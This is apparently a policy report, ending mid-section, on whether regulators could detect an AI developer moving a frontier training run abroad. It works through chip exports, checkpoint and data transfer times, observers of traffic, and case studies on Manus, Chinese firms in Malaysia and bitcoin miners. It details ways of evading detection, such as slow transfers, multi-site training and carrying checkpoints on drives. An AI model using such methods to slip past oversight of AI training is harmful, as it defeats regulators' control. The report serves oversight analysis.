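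The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has decided to require its own tool for some customers, which makes Foster's account more believable.

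The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. Officials could require location signals or only occasional inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner with notice of an inspection could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

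The bill is also aimed at a different problem, since its mechanisms have to show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, such as China. A developer that lawfully flew its own chips to Britain would not trigger that test, although the location records might still be useful to a regulator allowed to see them. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and somebody would have to verify it before the chip could connect. Depending on its terms, such a system could both reveal where a relocated cluster was and stop it from starting.

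### Trade statistics

Customs data can reveal a large unexplained movement of chips after the fact. The US government normally publishes monthly trade figures about five weeks after the month ends, so an export would appear about five to nine weeks after it left, depending on the day of the month. Taiwan publishes its first figures about a week after the month ends, so new chips shipped from its factories would appear within about one to five weeks.

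American export figures separate goods made in the United States from foreign-made goods that leave again largely unchanged. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, so moving a cluster abroad from an American data centre could show up as a jump in exports of foreign-made computers. At roughly $3 million a rack, the 167 racks in the example would be worth about $500 million. That would be obvious in trade with a country that usually buys few American computers, but easy to miss in trade with Mexico, which exchanges large volumes of servers and parts with the United States.

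Published statistics combine AI servers with other computers and don't name the exporter. The regulator could use a surprising total to decide which confidential filings to open, but it could have searched those filings weeks earlier. The statistics are more useful for tracking new chips shipped from Asia, because there may be no US filing to search.

### From shipment to a working cluster

If the receiving hall is ready, the developer can install chips quickly. Nvidia reported that xAI began training at Colossus 1 19 days after the first rack arrived. If flying the chips out and clearing customs took another week, training would start about four weeks after the first export filing. Few installations go that fast. At CoreWeave's earlier average of three months from delivery to revenue, the total would be about 14 weeks, and sending the racks by sea would add several more.

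Before a working cluster can be moved, technicians have to save the work in progress, drain liquid from the cooling system, disconnect thousands of cables and pack the racks. If that work takes another one to two weeks, the lead time from shutdown to restart is roughly 5 to 16 weeks.

Suppose training starts ten weeks after the first shipment and officials notice the filing after one week. An order that takes three months, or 13 weeks, would arrive too late:

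W = 10 − 1 − 13 = −4 weeks

The government could do better if the president immediately used existing powers to block further shipments, but a developer using three aircraft might already have sent everything. If the chips had needed an export licence, the regulator could have kept them in the country by not approving it.

Exporting thousands of current chips already in use at home is stronger evidence of a move than shipping new servers or old ones. Cloud companies regularly send new servers to foreign data centres, and owners export old ones for repair, resale or recycling, but they have much less reason to remove current chips that are earning money. If 20% of developers preparing a relocation exported such chips, compared with 1% of others, the likelihood ratio would be 20, and seeing such a shipment would raise a starting estimate of 1% to 17%. Finding no such shipment would lower the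 estimate only to about 0.8%, because most developers preparing a move would probably rent chips abroad instead.

The figures in the table apply if the chips travel by air to a data hall that is already finished. The base rates are guesses for one year and include shipments by cloud companies and landlords that serve a developer.

| Flow | Sign | Lead time (T) | Detection delay (D) | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
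| Chips removed from a US site | Many current chips shut down and packed | 5–16 weeks | Weeks to months; days if the chips report their location | About 5% |
| Chips removed from a US site | Licence application | 4–6 months | Near zero for BIS | About 1% |
| Chips removed from a US site | Export filing for thousands of current, used chips | 4–14 weeks | Hours with an automatic alert; otherwise weeks | About 1% |
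| Chips removed from a US site | Unusual total in US trade statistics | 4–14 weeks | 5–9 weeks | 10–20% |
| New chips from Asia | Large order for a foreign site | 6–12 months | Months, unless the chipmaker reports it | Over 50% |
| New chips from Asia | Licence application | 4–6 months | Near zero for BIS | 30–50% |
| New chips from Asia | Shipment from factory to foreign site | 4–14 weeks | Days from the chipmaker; 1–5 weeks from Taiwanese statistics | Over 50% |

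## Can unusual data transfers reveal a move in time?

However a developer moves training abroad, it has to load its own files there before it can start. Nearly every move involves some data egress (data leaving a company's or data centre's network), but the transfer may happen very late.

### What has to go abroad

A new training run needs code and data. Resuming an interrupted run also requires a checkpoint, which includes the optimizer state and the weights, the model's parameters saved as files. A developer that only wants to build on a finished model can send the weights alone. Reinforcement learning also requires environments, which combine practice tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, with software that scores the model's attempts.

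Weights leave the United States all the time, because a data centre abroad needs a full copy of a model to answer users' questions. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, requests to its models may run in any available location by default, and customers who want them to stay in the United States pay 1.1 times the standard price. AWS's *Regional availability by models* shows that Amazon's cloud customers can keep their requests within the EU, Japan or Australia, which is possible only if copies of the weights are already there.

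Transfers of code abroad are also unremarkable, since a developer with engineers in London or Dublin has to give them access to the code. A developer has less reason to send full sets of training data and environments abroad, because they are used only for training. But a foreign research office might need some of both for its experiments.

### Hours for a checkpoint, days for data

Take a model with one trillion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights come to about 2 terabytes. A checkpoint is much larger. *FastPersist* (2024) puts it at roughly 14 bytes per parameter for large models trained with Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Two of those bytes are the weight and the other 12 are optimizer state, so the full checkpoint is about 14 terabytes. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, it takes

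14 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours.

Other estimates of the checkpoint's size barely change this. MLCommons, which runs industry benchmarks, gives 15 terabytes for a model of this size, including 13.2 terabytes of optimizer state. Slides from OpenSFS (2026) give 18 terabytes for the same benchmark, which would take four hours to transfer. Some models are larger. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, a paper on training software, reports tests on a model with two trillion parameters, whose checkpoint would take a little over six hours by the 14-byte rule.

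A slower link doesn't help the regulator much either. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes 2 to 5 gigabits a second as relatively achievable over existing connections between data centres. At 2 gigabits a second, the 14-terabyte checkpoint takes about 16 hours to transfer.

The training data may be larger or smaller than people expect, depending on what is in it. Current language models learn from around 10^13 tokens of text, according to *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word, and at about four bytes each they would fill 40 terabytes. A developer would have five petabytes, 125 times as much, only if it also used a lot of images, audio or video, or kept large amounts of raw data. At 100 gigabits a second, that takes

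5 × 10^15 × 8 ÷ 10^11 = 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days.

The table assumes the link runs at full speed. The size for environments is illustrative, based on 10,000 environments of 2 gigabytes each.

| What the developer sends | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 100 gigabits a second | Does it already leave in ordinary business? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Gigabytes | Seconds | Seconds | Yes, if engineers work abroad |
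| Weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes, to serve users |
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | Seldom |
| Environments | 20 TB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | Sometimes |
| Text data | 40 TB | 9 hours | 53 minutes | Sometimes |
| Text, images, audio and video | 5 PB | 46 days | 4.6 days | Sometimes, in part |

The transfer itself therefore gives hours or days of warning. Suppose the checkpoint arrives in three hours and engineers spend three days testing it on the new cluster, so that T is about 0.1 months. Even if the regulator learned of the transfer the moment it began, a response time of three months would give

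W = 0.1 − 0 − 3 = −2.9 months.

A three-month run would be almost finished when the order took effect.

A developer could also send most of its files earlier and more slowly. Sending five petabytes over three months takes only about 5 gigabits a second. This would give a regulator more lead time, but the traffic would look more like ordinary business. The final checkpoint normally can't be sent until the run at home stops. If a pause has already stopped the run, though, the last checkpoint stays current, and the developer can take a week to send it, at less than 0.2 gigabits a second.

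### Why optimizer state is stronger evidence than weights

For every parameter, Adam stores a running average of the recent adjustments calculated from the training data, and a running average of their squares. It uses both to calculate how far to move the parameter next. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the parameter too. At four bytes each, these three numbers make up the 12 bytes. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) measured a model of seven billion parameters. Its weights took up 13 gigabytes and its optimizer state took up 82.

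A data centre that only serves users does not need any of those 82 gigabytes. A developer that exports optimizer state is therefore keeping open the option of training from that checkpoint abroad, while one that exports only weights may just have customers there.

Many relocations would not involve sending optimizer state, however. A developer starting a new run abroad has none to send. One that finished pretraining at home and moved only the reinforcement learning could send the weights and start with a fresh optimizer state. People who download a public model routinely train it further from the weights alone, so the optimizer state, which Maurya and colleagues call essential for restarting training, is essential only for resuming a run exactly. A developer that sent only the weights halfway through pretraining might lose some progress while the run stabilized, and some would accept that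 loss to avoid attention.

The earlier example, in which 60% of developers preparing a move and 3% of others exported optimizer state, therefore probably overstated the strength of this evidence. If the shares were 40% and 5%, the likelihood ratio would be 8, and an export would raise the estimated probability of a move from 1% to 7.5%. That would justify asking the developer about the export, but not blocking a contract.

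### Backups and training across several sites

Developers copy checkpoints constantly, mostly to guard against hardware failure. Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, examined 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (2025). In one run of an 800-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes. Those copies went to storage serving the cluster, but a cautious company might also keep one in another country in case of fire or war. Sending one 11-terabyte checkpoint abroad each day would use about 1 gigabit per second of bandwidth. A developer with such a backup could relocate the run and lose no more than a day's progress, without any unusual-looking transfer.

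Lawful training across several sites is harder to distinguish from a relocation. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) notes that Google trained its Gemini models across multiple data centres and that the INTELLECT-1 project trained a ten-billion-parameter model across three continents. Developers may also spread training across sites because of privacy law. *ScaleAcross* (2026) describes arrangements in which each country's data stays inside its borders while the sites exchange updates to a shared model.

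Distance has so far kept developers from routinely training the largest models across several sites. In conventional training, every site has to wait for the others after each step, and the Corning simulation of fibre delays found that even tens to hundreds of kilometres can leave chips idle much of the time. Newer methods reduce the waiting by letting each site work alone for longer. Douillard and colleagues at Google used one such method to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four American regions. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for the conventional method.

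If a developer used such a method to train at home and abroad at once, the foreign site would hold a working copy of the model throughout. Google's team deliberately caused hardware failures in tests, and training continued even after whole groups of chips dropped out. A developer could likewise switch off its American chips and continue training abroad. The foreign site might need more chips to finish in reasonable time, but it wouldn't need a last transfer from home.

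Reinforcement learning can also produce very large flows of weights. One group of chips generates answers while another uses them to update the model, then sends the updated weights back to the first group. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company ByteDance that can do this between data centres, typically every few to tens of minutes. If a developer sent 2 terabytes of weights to a foreign data centre every ten minutes, it would send 288 terabytes a day. Sending one 14-terabyte checkpoint as well would add about 5% to that day's total.

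Optimizer state will become a weaker sign as these practices spread. If 40% of developers that were leaving sent it abroad, but so did 20% of those that weren't, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2, and a transfer would raise the estimate only from 1% to 2%.

### Who could notice

Encryption scrambles a file's contents but leaves the delivery address readable, because the network needs it to route the file. An outsider can therefore usually see which two addresses are communicating, when, and how much data passes between them. A private connection can hide some of that too, since outsiders may see only its two ends.

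| Observer | What it can see when traffic is encrypted | Duty to report a lawful transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | File names, the employee or program that sent them, volume and destination | None to the government; reports to management |
| Cloud provider | Volume, destination and billing records; some storage activity | Generally none |
| Network operator | Volume, timing and the ends of the connection | Generally none |
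| Intelligence agency | Much the same as the network operator, if it has access to the link | Depends on its instructions and legal powers |

The developer's security team has by far the best view, because it can record activity before the data is encrypted and so distinguish optimizer state from other files of the same size. But its job is to detect theft, and a transfer approved by the chief executive is not theft. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to report certain serious incidents, but these do not include an authorised copy to the company's own cluster. A regulator would have to rely on an employee who knew what the transfer was for and chose to report it.

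A cloud provider knows which account sent the data and to which region, partly because it often charges for the transfer. If the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider may not know what the files contain, and a 14-terabyte transfer could be one checkpoint or seven sets of weights. Federal privacy law generally stops American cloud and telephone companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, so officials would need a legal order or the customer's consent, except in an emergency.

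The network operator knows less about the files but might get earlier notice. A developer that wants a dedicated high-capacity line to a foreign site has to order it, and installation can take weeks or months. But cloud companies order such lines routinely, and a running foreign cluster probably has one already.

An intelligence agency could combine traffic on international cables with other information, such as a tip about the destination. But an American agency faces strict legal limits on targeting an American company, and a court might not accept plans to rent computers in a friendly country as sufficient grounds. Experts who have designed AI agreements don't seem to expect much from this kind of intelligence. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include cyber or signals intelligence to find hidden computing capacity, while five include protection for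 whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective.

A government could make it mandatory to report exports of optimizer state, or apply export controls to the models themselves. Voluntary reporting seems unlikely. In *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a specialist in open-source intelligence called voluntary sharing of AI safety data "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

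### The record of anomaly detection

Software can learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything else. Security teams have tried this for years, with mixed results. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. One, a security engineer who had worked on automatic tools for flagging odd behaviour by servers and browsers, said of those attempts, "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written rules for known threats had worked better.

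This is one engineer's experience, and it wasn't about outbound data transfers. Other experts in the same study still favoured anomaly detection, because nobody can write a rule for a threat that has never been seen. They accepted that a capable adversary could make its behaviour look normal.

The developer's own security team doesn't have to settle that argument to detect a relocation, because it knows where the checkpoints are and can write a specific rule, such as an alert whenever optimizer state is sent to an address outside the country. An outside observer usually has only transfer volumes and addresses, so it has to rely on the kind of detection that disappointed the engineer.

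The volume of data leaving a site can help reveal a move if the site normally has little traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that companies serving models often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day at their data centres, and argues that fast bulk transfers are easier to detect than slow leaks. At a site that handles 500 gigabytes a day, a 14-terabyte checkpoint equals four weeks of ordinary traffic. A developer that hid the transfer by adding only 10% to each day's total would need 280 days to complete it. But frontier developers also have busier sites, where the transfer would stand out less, particularly if those sites already exchange weights or training data with other data centres.

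False alarms are the other difficulty. If a regulator monitored 50 data-centre links and its software wrongly flagged each link on one day in 1,000, the regulator would get about 18 false alarms a year. If a developer relocated a run once in ten years, there would be more than 180 false alarms for each real transfer, and the regulator would have a few hours to work out whether each alarm was real.

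Slowing the transfer might be more useful than detecting it. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the bandwidth into and out of groups of chips, so that the chips can send text to users but can't efficiently join a training run spread over many sites. If a government capped a whole building's outgoing traffic at 50 megabits a second, the site could still send about 540 gigabytes a day, but sending a checkpoint would take 26 days. The cap would also prevent a lot of legitimate work, so it is hard to imagine a government imposing it on an ordinary training site before a pause.

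### Carrying the files on drives

Even a strict limit on network traffic would not stop a developer from copying its files to physical drives and flying them abroad, as Chinese engineers did with training data they took to Malaysia. Hard disks that hold 30 terabytes are on sale, so one disk can hold the whole checkpoint and about 170 can hold five petabytes.

Shipping drives isn't always faster than sending data over a network. A hard disk that writes 250 megabytes a second needs almost 16 hours to record the checkpoint, five times as long as the 10-gigabit link needs to send it. For the five petabytes, a team could fill all 170 disks at once in about a day and a half, fly them out, and spend another day and a half unloading them. This would take about four days in total, close to the time needed over a 100-gigabit connection.

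The network operator and the cloud provider's traffic monitors would see nothing unusual if the data moved on disks. The developer's security team could still log the copying, and customs officers might ask about a crate of 170 disks, though probably not about one disk in a traveller's bag. Developers with fast network connections seldom need to carry checkpoints by hand, so an employee who learned of such a trip would have more reason to be suspicious of it than of an ordinary upload.

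### Estimates for each transfer

The lead times below assume that the foreign cluster is ready or nearly ready, and they include a few days for testing the files. The detection delays are how long the regulator would take to notice, since the developer's own staff may know at once. The base rates are guesses for one year.

| Sign | Lead time (T) | Detection delay (D) | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
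| Order for a dedicated line to a foreign site | 1–4 months | Months or never, unless the operator reports it | Over 50% |
| Large training data sets or environments sent abroad | 1 week–3 months | Months or never, without a leak | 30–50% |
| Weights sent abroad | No dependable lead time | Days, if the developer advertises the service | Over 75% |
| Optimizer state sent abroad over a network | Hours to 1 week | Months or never, without a leak or a duty to report | About 5%, probably rising |
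| Checkpoint carried abroad on drives | 1 day–1 week | Usually after the run starts, if ever | Under 1% |
| Switch to a foreign site that already holds a current checkpoint | Hours to days | Usually after the run starts | Under 5% |

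## What signs appeared before real relocations?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved a training run abroad to escape its own government. Three other moves are similar enough to test some of the estimates above. The Chinese start-up Manus moved its headquarters and engineers to Singapore. Chinese AI developers rented clusters in Southeast Asia to get American chips, and bitcoin miners shipped their machines out of China after China banned mining in 2021.

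### Manus

Manus left China, unlike Anthropic, which stayed in the United States despite the British offer. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Its founders developed the agent in China and released it in March 2025.

| Date | Event | When outsiders could see it | Official action in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Founders register a Singapore company | At once, in Singapore's register | None known |
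| June 2025 | Singapore company takes a real office; its filings list a local home address for the chief executive | At once, in the register | None known |
| 18 June 2025 | A co-founder tells a conference that the headquarters is in Singapore | Same day | None known |
| 8–11 July 2025 | Reports of engineers moving and layoffs in China | Same days | Officials privately agree to the move, date unknown |
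| August 2025 | Offices in China stand empty | Same month, in the press | None known |
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta | Same day | None |
| 8 January 2026 | Commerce ministry comments on the deal | Same day | First public step: a review |
| March 2026 | Officials question two founders | 25 March, in the press | Founders told to stay in China |
| 27 April 2026 | Planning agency rules on the deal | Same day | Order to cancel the purchase |

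The earliest sign was the Singapore company, registered 22 months before co-founder Zhang Tao announced the new headquarters. The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a deal that goes to the heart* (2026) suggests that the founders were already planning a move when they registered it. That lead time is much longer than the 0–3 months estimated above for a new subsidiary. But start-ups often set up a company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands so that foreign investors can buy shares, so an official who saw the registration in 2023 would have had little reason to expect a relocation.

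The register showed clearer signs in June 2025, when the Singapore company replaced a secretarial firm's address with a WeWork office and its filings listed an identification number for the chief executive, Xiao Hong, of the kind that goes with a long-term visa. A company that exists only to receive investment needs neither the office nor the visa. However, SuperAI's *The Future of General AI Agents* (2025) dates Zhang's talk to 18 June, so the changes preceded the announcement by less than three weeks, if they preceded it at all.

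Signs of withdrawal at home became public last, almost three weeks after Manus had announced its move. *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported on 8 July that more than 40 core technical staff had moved and that Manus, which had about 120 employees in China at the time, was offering severance to those it left behind. Days later, the company seemed to have emptied its Chinese social media accounts, and a former employee confirmed that a planned collaboration with Alibaba would not go ahead, according to *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (City News Service, 2025).

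The Chinese government took its first public step on 8 January 2026, when the commerce ministry said it would assess whether Meta's purchase complied with Chinese law. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* calls this the ministry's first official response. It came 204 days after Zhang's talk, but only 10 days after the Meta announcement.

Beijing probably knew about the move for most of the 204 days. *China's Meta backlash renders Manus Model 'officially dead'*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald based on unnamed sources, reports that officials there were alarmed when the staff left in July. They eventually agreed to the departure on condition that Manus keep close ties to China's technology industry. The first official step was therefore private and came sometime between July and December. Beijing tolerated the move until Manus agreed to sell itself to an American company.

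By then the ministry was also considering whether moving staff and technology to Singapore, and then selling the company, required an export licence, according to Tech Monitor's *China reviews Meta-Manus deal over technology transfer concerns*. A licensing rule that clearly covered the move would have forced Manus to notify Beijing before the engineers left.

The government blocked the deal 109 days after the ministry announced its review. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a Chinese security review has stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, which add up to 21 weeks. If this review began with the January announcement, it took about 16 weeks. The order came 119 days after the purchase became public, so a three-month training run that began that day would have finished about a month before the order.

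Beijing still had power over the founders, who were Chinese citizens. In March officials summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both men lived in Singapore but attended, and officials then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* adds that the Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, and that the commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

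Beijing has not said when its officials first learned of the move, when they agreed to it or when the formal security review began. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the planning agency's one-line order gave no reasons. The departure dates of individual engineers are also unknown, because the first count appeared after they had gone. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 204 days Beijing spent finding out about the move, negotiating over it or accepting it.

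Cancelling the purchase then took months. By the time of the order, Manus's employees had joined Meta's AI team and some of its investors had been paid, according to *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026). In June, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had put up a data barrier between the two companies and that Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy it back. Manus planned to delete some users' data from the Meta period on 23 and 24 August, according to *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (China Daily, 2026), and it was independent again by early September. But deleting data can't remove what Meta's engineers learned from working with Manus for months. A regulator trying to reverse a finished training run would have a similar problem, because copies of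 the model could remain.

Manus is a poor guide to the technical side of a relocation, because it did not train frontier models. Its product runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude, and Malay Mail (2025) reports that Manus denied needing advanced Nvidia chips. US government scrutiny curtailed its attempt to train a smaller model of its own. The move therefore didn't require a large training cluster or the transfer of an unfinished frontier training run.

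Manus also had a different motive, as it was responding mainly to pressure from Washington. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) points out that the company moved almost immediately after the US Treasury questioned an American investment in it. Manus announced its new headquarters on a conference stage. A developer escaping an order from its own government would be unlikely to announce its move that way, so a regulator should expect fewer public signs than Manus gave.

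### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies were training AI models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia. The practice had reportedly grown since April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes an unnamed Chinese developer that was already using a Malaysian data centre in July 2024. A regulator that began looking for offshore training only when the H20 restriction took effect would have started nine months late.

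| Date | Event | Who could see it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Developer uses a Malaysian data centre through a Singapore subsidiary | Developer and landlord |
| Late 2024 | Landlord asks it to work through a Malaysian company instead | Developer and landlord |
| Late 2024 or later | Developer registers a company in Kuala Lumpur | Anyone who searched the register for it |
| About January–March 2025 | Engineers spend more than eight weeks preparing data and software | Developer's staff |
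| Early March 2025 | Four engineers fly to Malaysia with 60 drives | Developer's staff; customs, if they had opened the bags |
| March–April 2025 | Malaysian imports of processors from Taiwan jump | Anyone, within weeks, from trade statistics |
| By 12 June 2025 | Engineers return to China with the results | Developer's staff |
| 12 June 2025 | The Wall Street Journal publishes its report | Everyone |

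The public learned of the trip about 14 weeks after it happened, when the engineers were already home and it was too late for Malaysia to stop the training run. Malaysia then responded quickly and was checking the claims by 19 June, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

#### How much data the engineers carried

Huang and Lin report that the four engineers each packed 15 hard drives and that the drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* attributes 80 terabytes to each drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes. That is almost certainly wrong, because even sixty 30-terabyte hard disks would hold only 1.8 petabytes. If 80 terabytes was the total, each drive held about 1.3 terabytes, an ordinary amount.

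The engineers flew the drives out because they thought an internet transfer could take months. At the smaller figure of 80 terabytes, the transfer would take less than 18 hours over the 10-gigabit link used in the earlier examples, but 74 days at 100 megabits a second. The company may have had only a slow connection out of China.

The developer had rented about 300 servers. If each held eight chips, as is common, the cluster had about 2,400 chips, or 8% of the 30,000 H100s in the earlier three-month example. If they were H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would have taken more than three years. The project was much smaller than a frontier run, and so easier to hide.

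The engineers brought home several hundred gigabytes of data, including the trained model's parameters. That would fit on one of the drives they had taken out. A customs officer searching for large quantities of data would have had a better chance of finding them on the outward journey. The engineers made that harder by spreading the drives across four suitcases, instead of packing them all in one as they had on an earlier trip.

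#### What was public before the press reports

The Kuala Lumpur company appeared in Malaysia's public register, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Neither detail linked the company to the developer. Malaysia registers tens of thousands of companies a year, so the entry was useful only to someone who already knew which company to look for.

Public trade statistics also showed that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. Malaysian data centres were filling quickly, but the statistics did not identify the customers, and both Western and Chinese customers were using the region. At roughly $350,000 each, the 300 rented servers would have cost about $105 million, or 3% of the two-month total. They were probably in place before most of those imports arrived,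 so even monthly checks of the figures would not have revealed this project.

The landlord knew far more, but it helped to conceal the customer. The two companies thought a Malaysian tenant would attract less scrutiny than the Singapore subsidiary from Nvidia and its vendors, which had tightened their checks on who was using their chips. The estimates above assume that a landlord might be slow to tell a regulator about a lease, but this landlord had a commercial reason never to do so.

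Watching construction would have been misleading too. Huang and Lin describe another Malaysian site, where a Beijing technology company took over a lease for 200 servers that the owner had originally intended for an American cloud company. One Malaysian investment fund bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to lease out after finding customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, so purchase records would have identified the fund rather than the companies using the chips.

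The data preparation would have been the most useful of these signs to a regulator. It began at least eight weeks before the flight, because the engineers knew that major changes would be difficult once the data was in Malaysia. A developer with a fast connection could fix mistakes remotely, so it would need less preparation. The regulator would also have needed an informant on the team to learn of it.

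These companies went abroad to get chips, not to escape their own government, and they had more reason to hide from American export officials and Nvidia's auditors than from Beijing. The United States was trying to detect the activity without a home regulator's powers, such as questioning the developer's staff or demanding its contracts. An American regulator watching an American developer should therefore be able to learn of a lease sooner, if it asks. The export rule that narrowed the exemption for remote computing took effect 17 months after the Wall Street Journal report.

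### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to win new coins by making huge numbers of guesses. Their total guesses per second, called the hashrate, measures how much mining equipment is running worldwide. Anyone can estimate it from the public record of how quickly miners win, so when China banned mining in June 2021, outsiders could watch a large number of machines shut down and start up again elsewhere.

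Locating the machines took longer. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the hashrate from the internet addresses of miners who connect to several large groups, called pools.

| Date | What happened | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019–April 2021 | China's share falls from 75.5% to 46%; the US share rises from 4.1% to 16.8% | Full figures published after the ban |
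| June 2021 | China bans mining | At once; the fall in total hashrate was visible within days |
| July 2021 | China's measured share reaches zero | By October 2021 |
| August 2021 | The US has 35.4%, Kazakhstan 18.1% and Russia 11% | October 2021 |
| Mid-October 2021 | Total hashrate is still about 15% below its peak | Same day |
| January 2022 | The US has 37.8%, China 21.1% and Kazakhstan 13.2% | Spring 2022 |
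| By late April 2022 | Total hashrate has passed its old peak | Same day |

China's share of Bitcoin mining was shrinking long before the ban. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* puts the drop at almost 30 percentage points in 19 months. Some of that drop could reflect new mines in other countries rather than machines leaving China.

#### How fast the machines moved

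DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) gives China's hashrate in May 2021 as 70.9 exahashes a second, or 44% of the world total. (An exahash is 10^18 guesses.) By August the United States had 42.7, and Blockworks' *China's Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here's Why* gives its share as 35.4%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the Chinese fleet had restarted abroad:

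World total in May = 70.9 ÷ 0.44 = 161.1

Outside China in May = 161.1 − 70.9 = 90.2

World total in August = 42.7 ÷ 0.354 = 120.6

Growth outside China = 120.6 − 90.2 = 30.4

30.4 ÷ 70.9 = 43%

The Ghana Report's *US leads Bitcoin mining as China ban takes effect* cites Cambridge's estimate that global mining fell 38% and then rebounded 20% over July and August. These figures also give a total of about 120.

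About two months after the ban, at most 43% of China's lost capacity had reappeared in other countries. The true proportion was probably lower, because some of the growth must have come from new machines. This is broadly consistent with the earlier estimate that chips removed from an American data centre would need 5 to 16 weeks to restart abroad, since the fastest miners took weeks and many others needed several months.

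Total hashrate took between four and ten months to recover after the ban. It was still below its peak in mid-October 2021, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* reports a new record in data up to 22 April 2022. But total hashrate is a poor measure of when the last Chinese machines restarted, because newly made machines could replace the lost hashrate while old ones sat in storage.

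The location data also had a serious weakness, because a miner could make a machine in Sichuan appear to be in another country by routing its traffic through a server there. China's measured share rose from zero in August 2021 to 21.1% in January 2022, which Cambridge attributes to a surge in covert mining. Some of those miners may never have stopped, and Cambridge may have counted their machines as foreign during the summer. If so, even less of the fleet had moved by August than the calculation suggests.

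Such deception matters for AI because a regulator might also use internet addresses to locate a cluster. The covert mining suggests that some operators will respond to a ban by staying in the country and hiding their work. A regulator watching only for shipments and foreign leases would miss a developer that did the same.

#### Why AI chips would behave differently

An AI training cluster would be slower to move than the same amount of cryptocurrency mining equipment. Mining machines work independently and need only a slow internet connection, so a miner can plug in the first container-load and earn money while the others are still at sea. A training cluster is of little use until most of its racks have arrived and the network joining them works. Many current AI chips also need liquid cooling, while mining machines can run in a simple shed with fans.

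However, a developer would move much less equipment. Mining machines in use in 2021 typically needed about 50 to 100 joules for every trillion guesses. At that rate, China's fleet drew about 3.5 to 7 gigawatts, or roughly 90 to 180 times the 40 megawatts in the earlier training example. The miners also had to leave at the same time and compete for the same foreign sites. A single developer could reserve a hall before shutting anything down, then send its chips by air.

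The 2021 migration is therefore better evidence of how a whole industry leaves under a sudden ban than of how one company moves one training run. A regulator that used the four-to-ten-month recovery as its lead time would almost certainly expect too much warning. The machines that restarted within weeks are a better comparison for a developer that had prepared to move.

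## Could a regulator act before the run begins?

After China banned bitcoin mining, the miners who relocated fastest were running again abroad within weeks. A developer that rents a finished cluster abroad could move as quickly. A government can stop a training run there before it starts only if it learns of the plan early or can issue an order within days of finding out.

### What developers have to report

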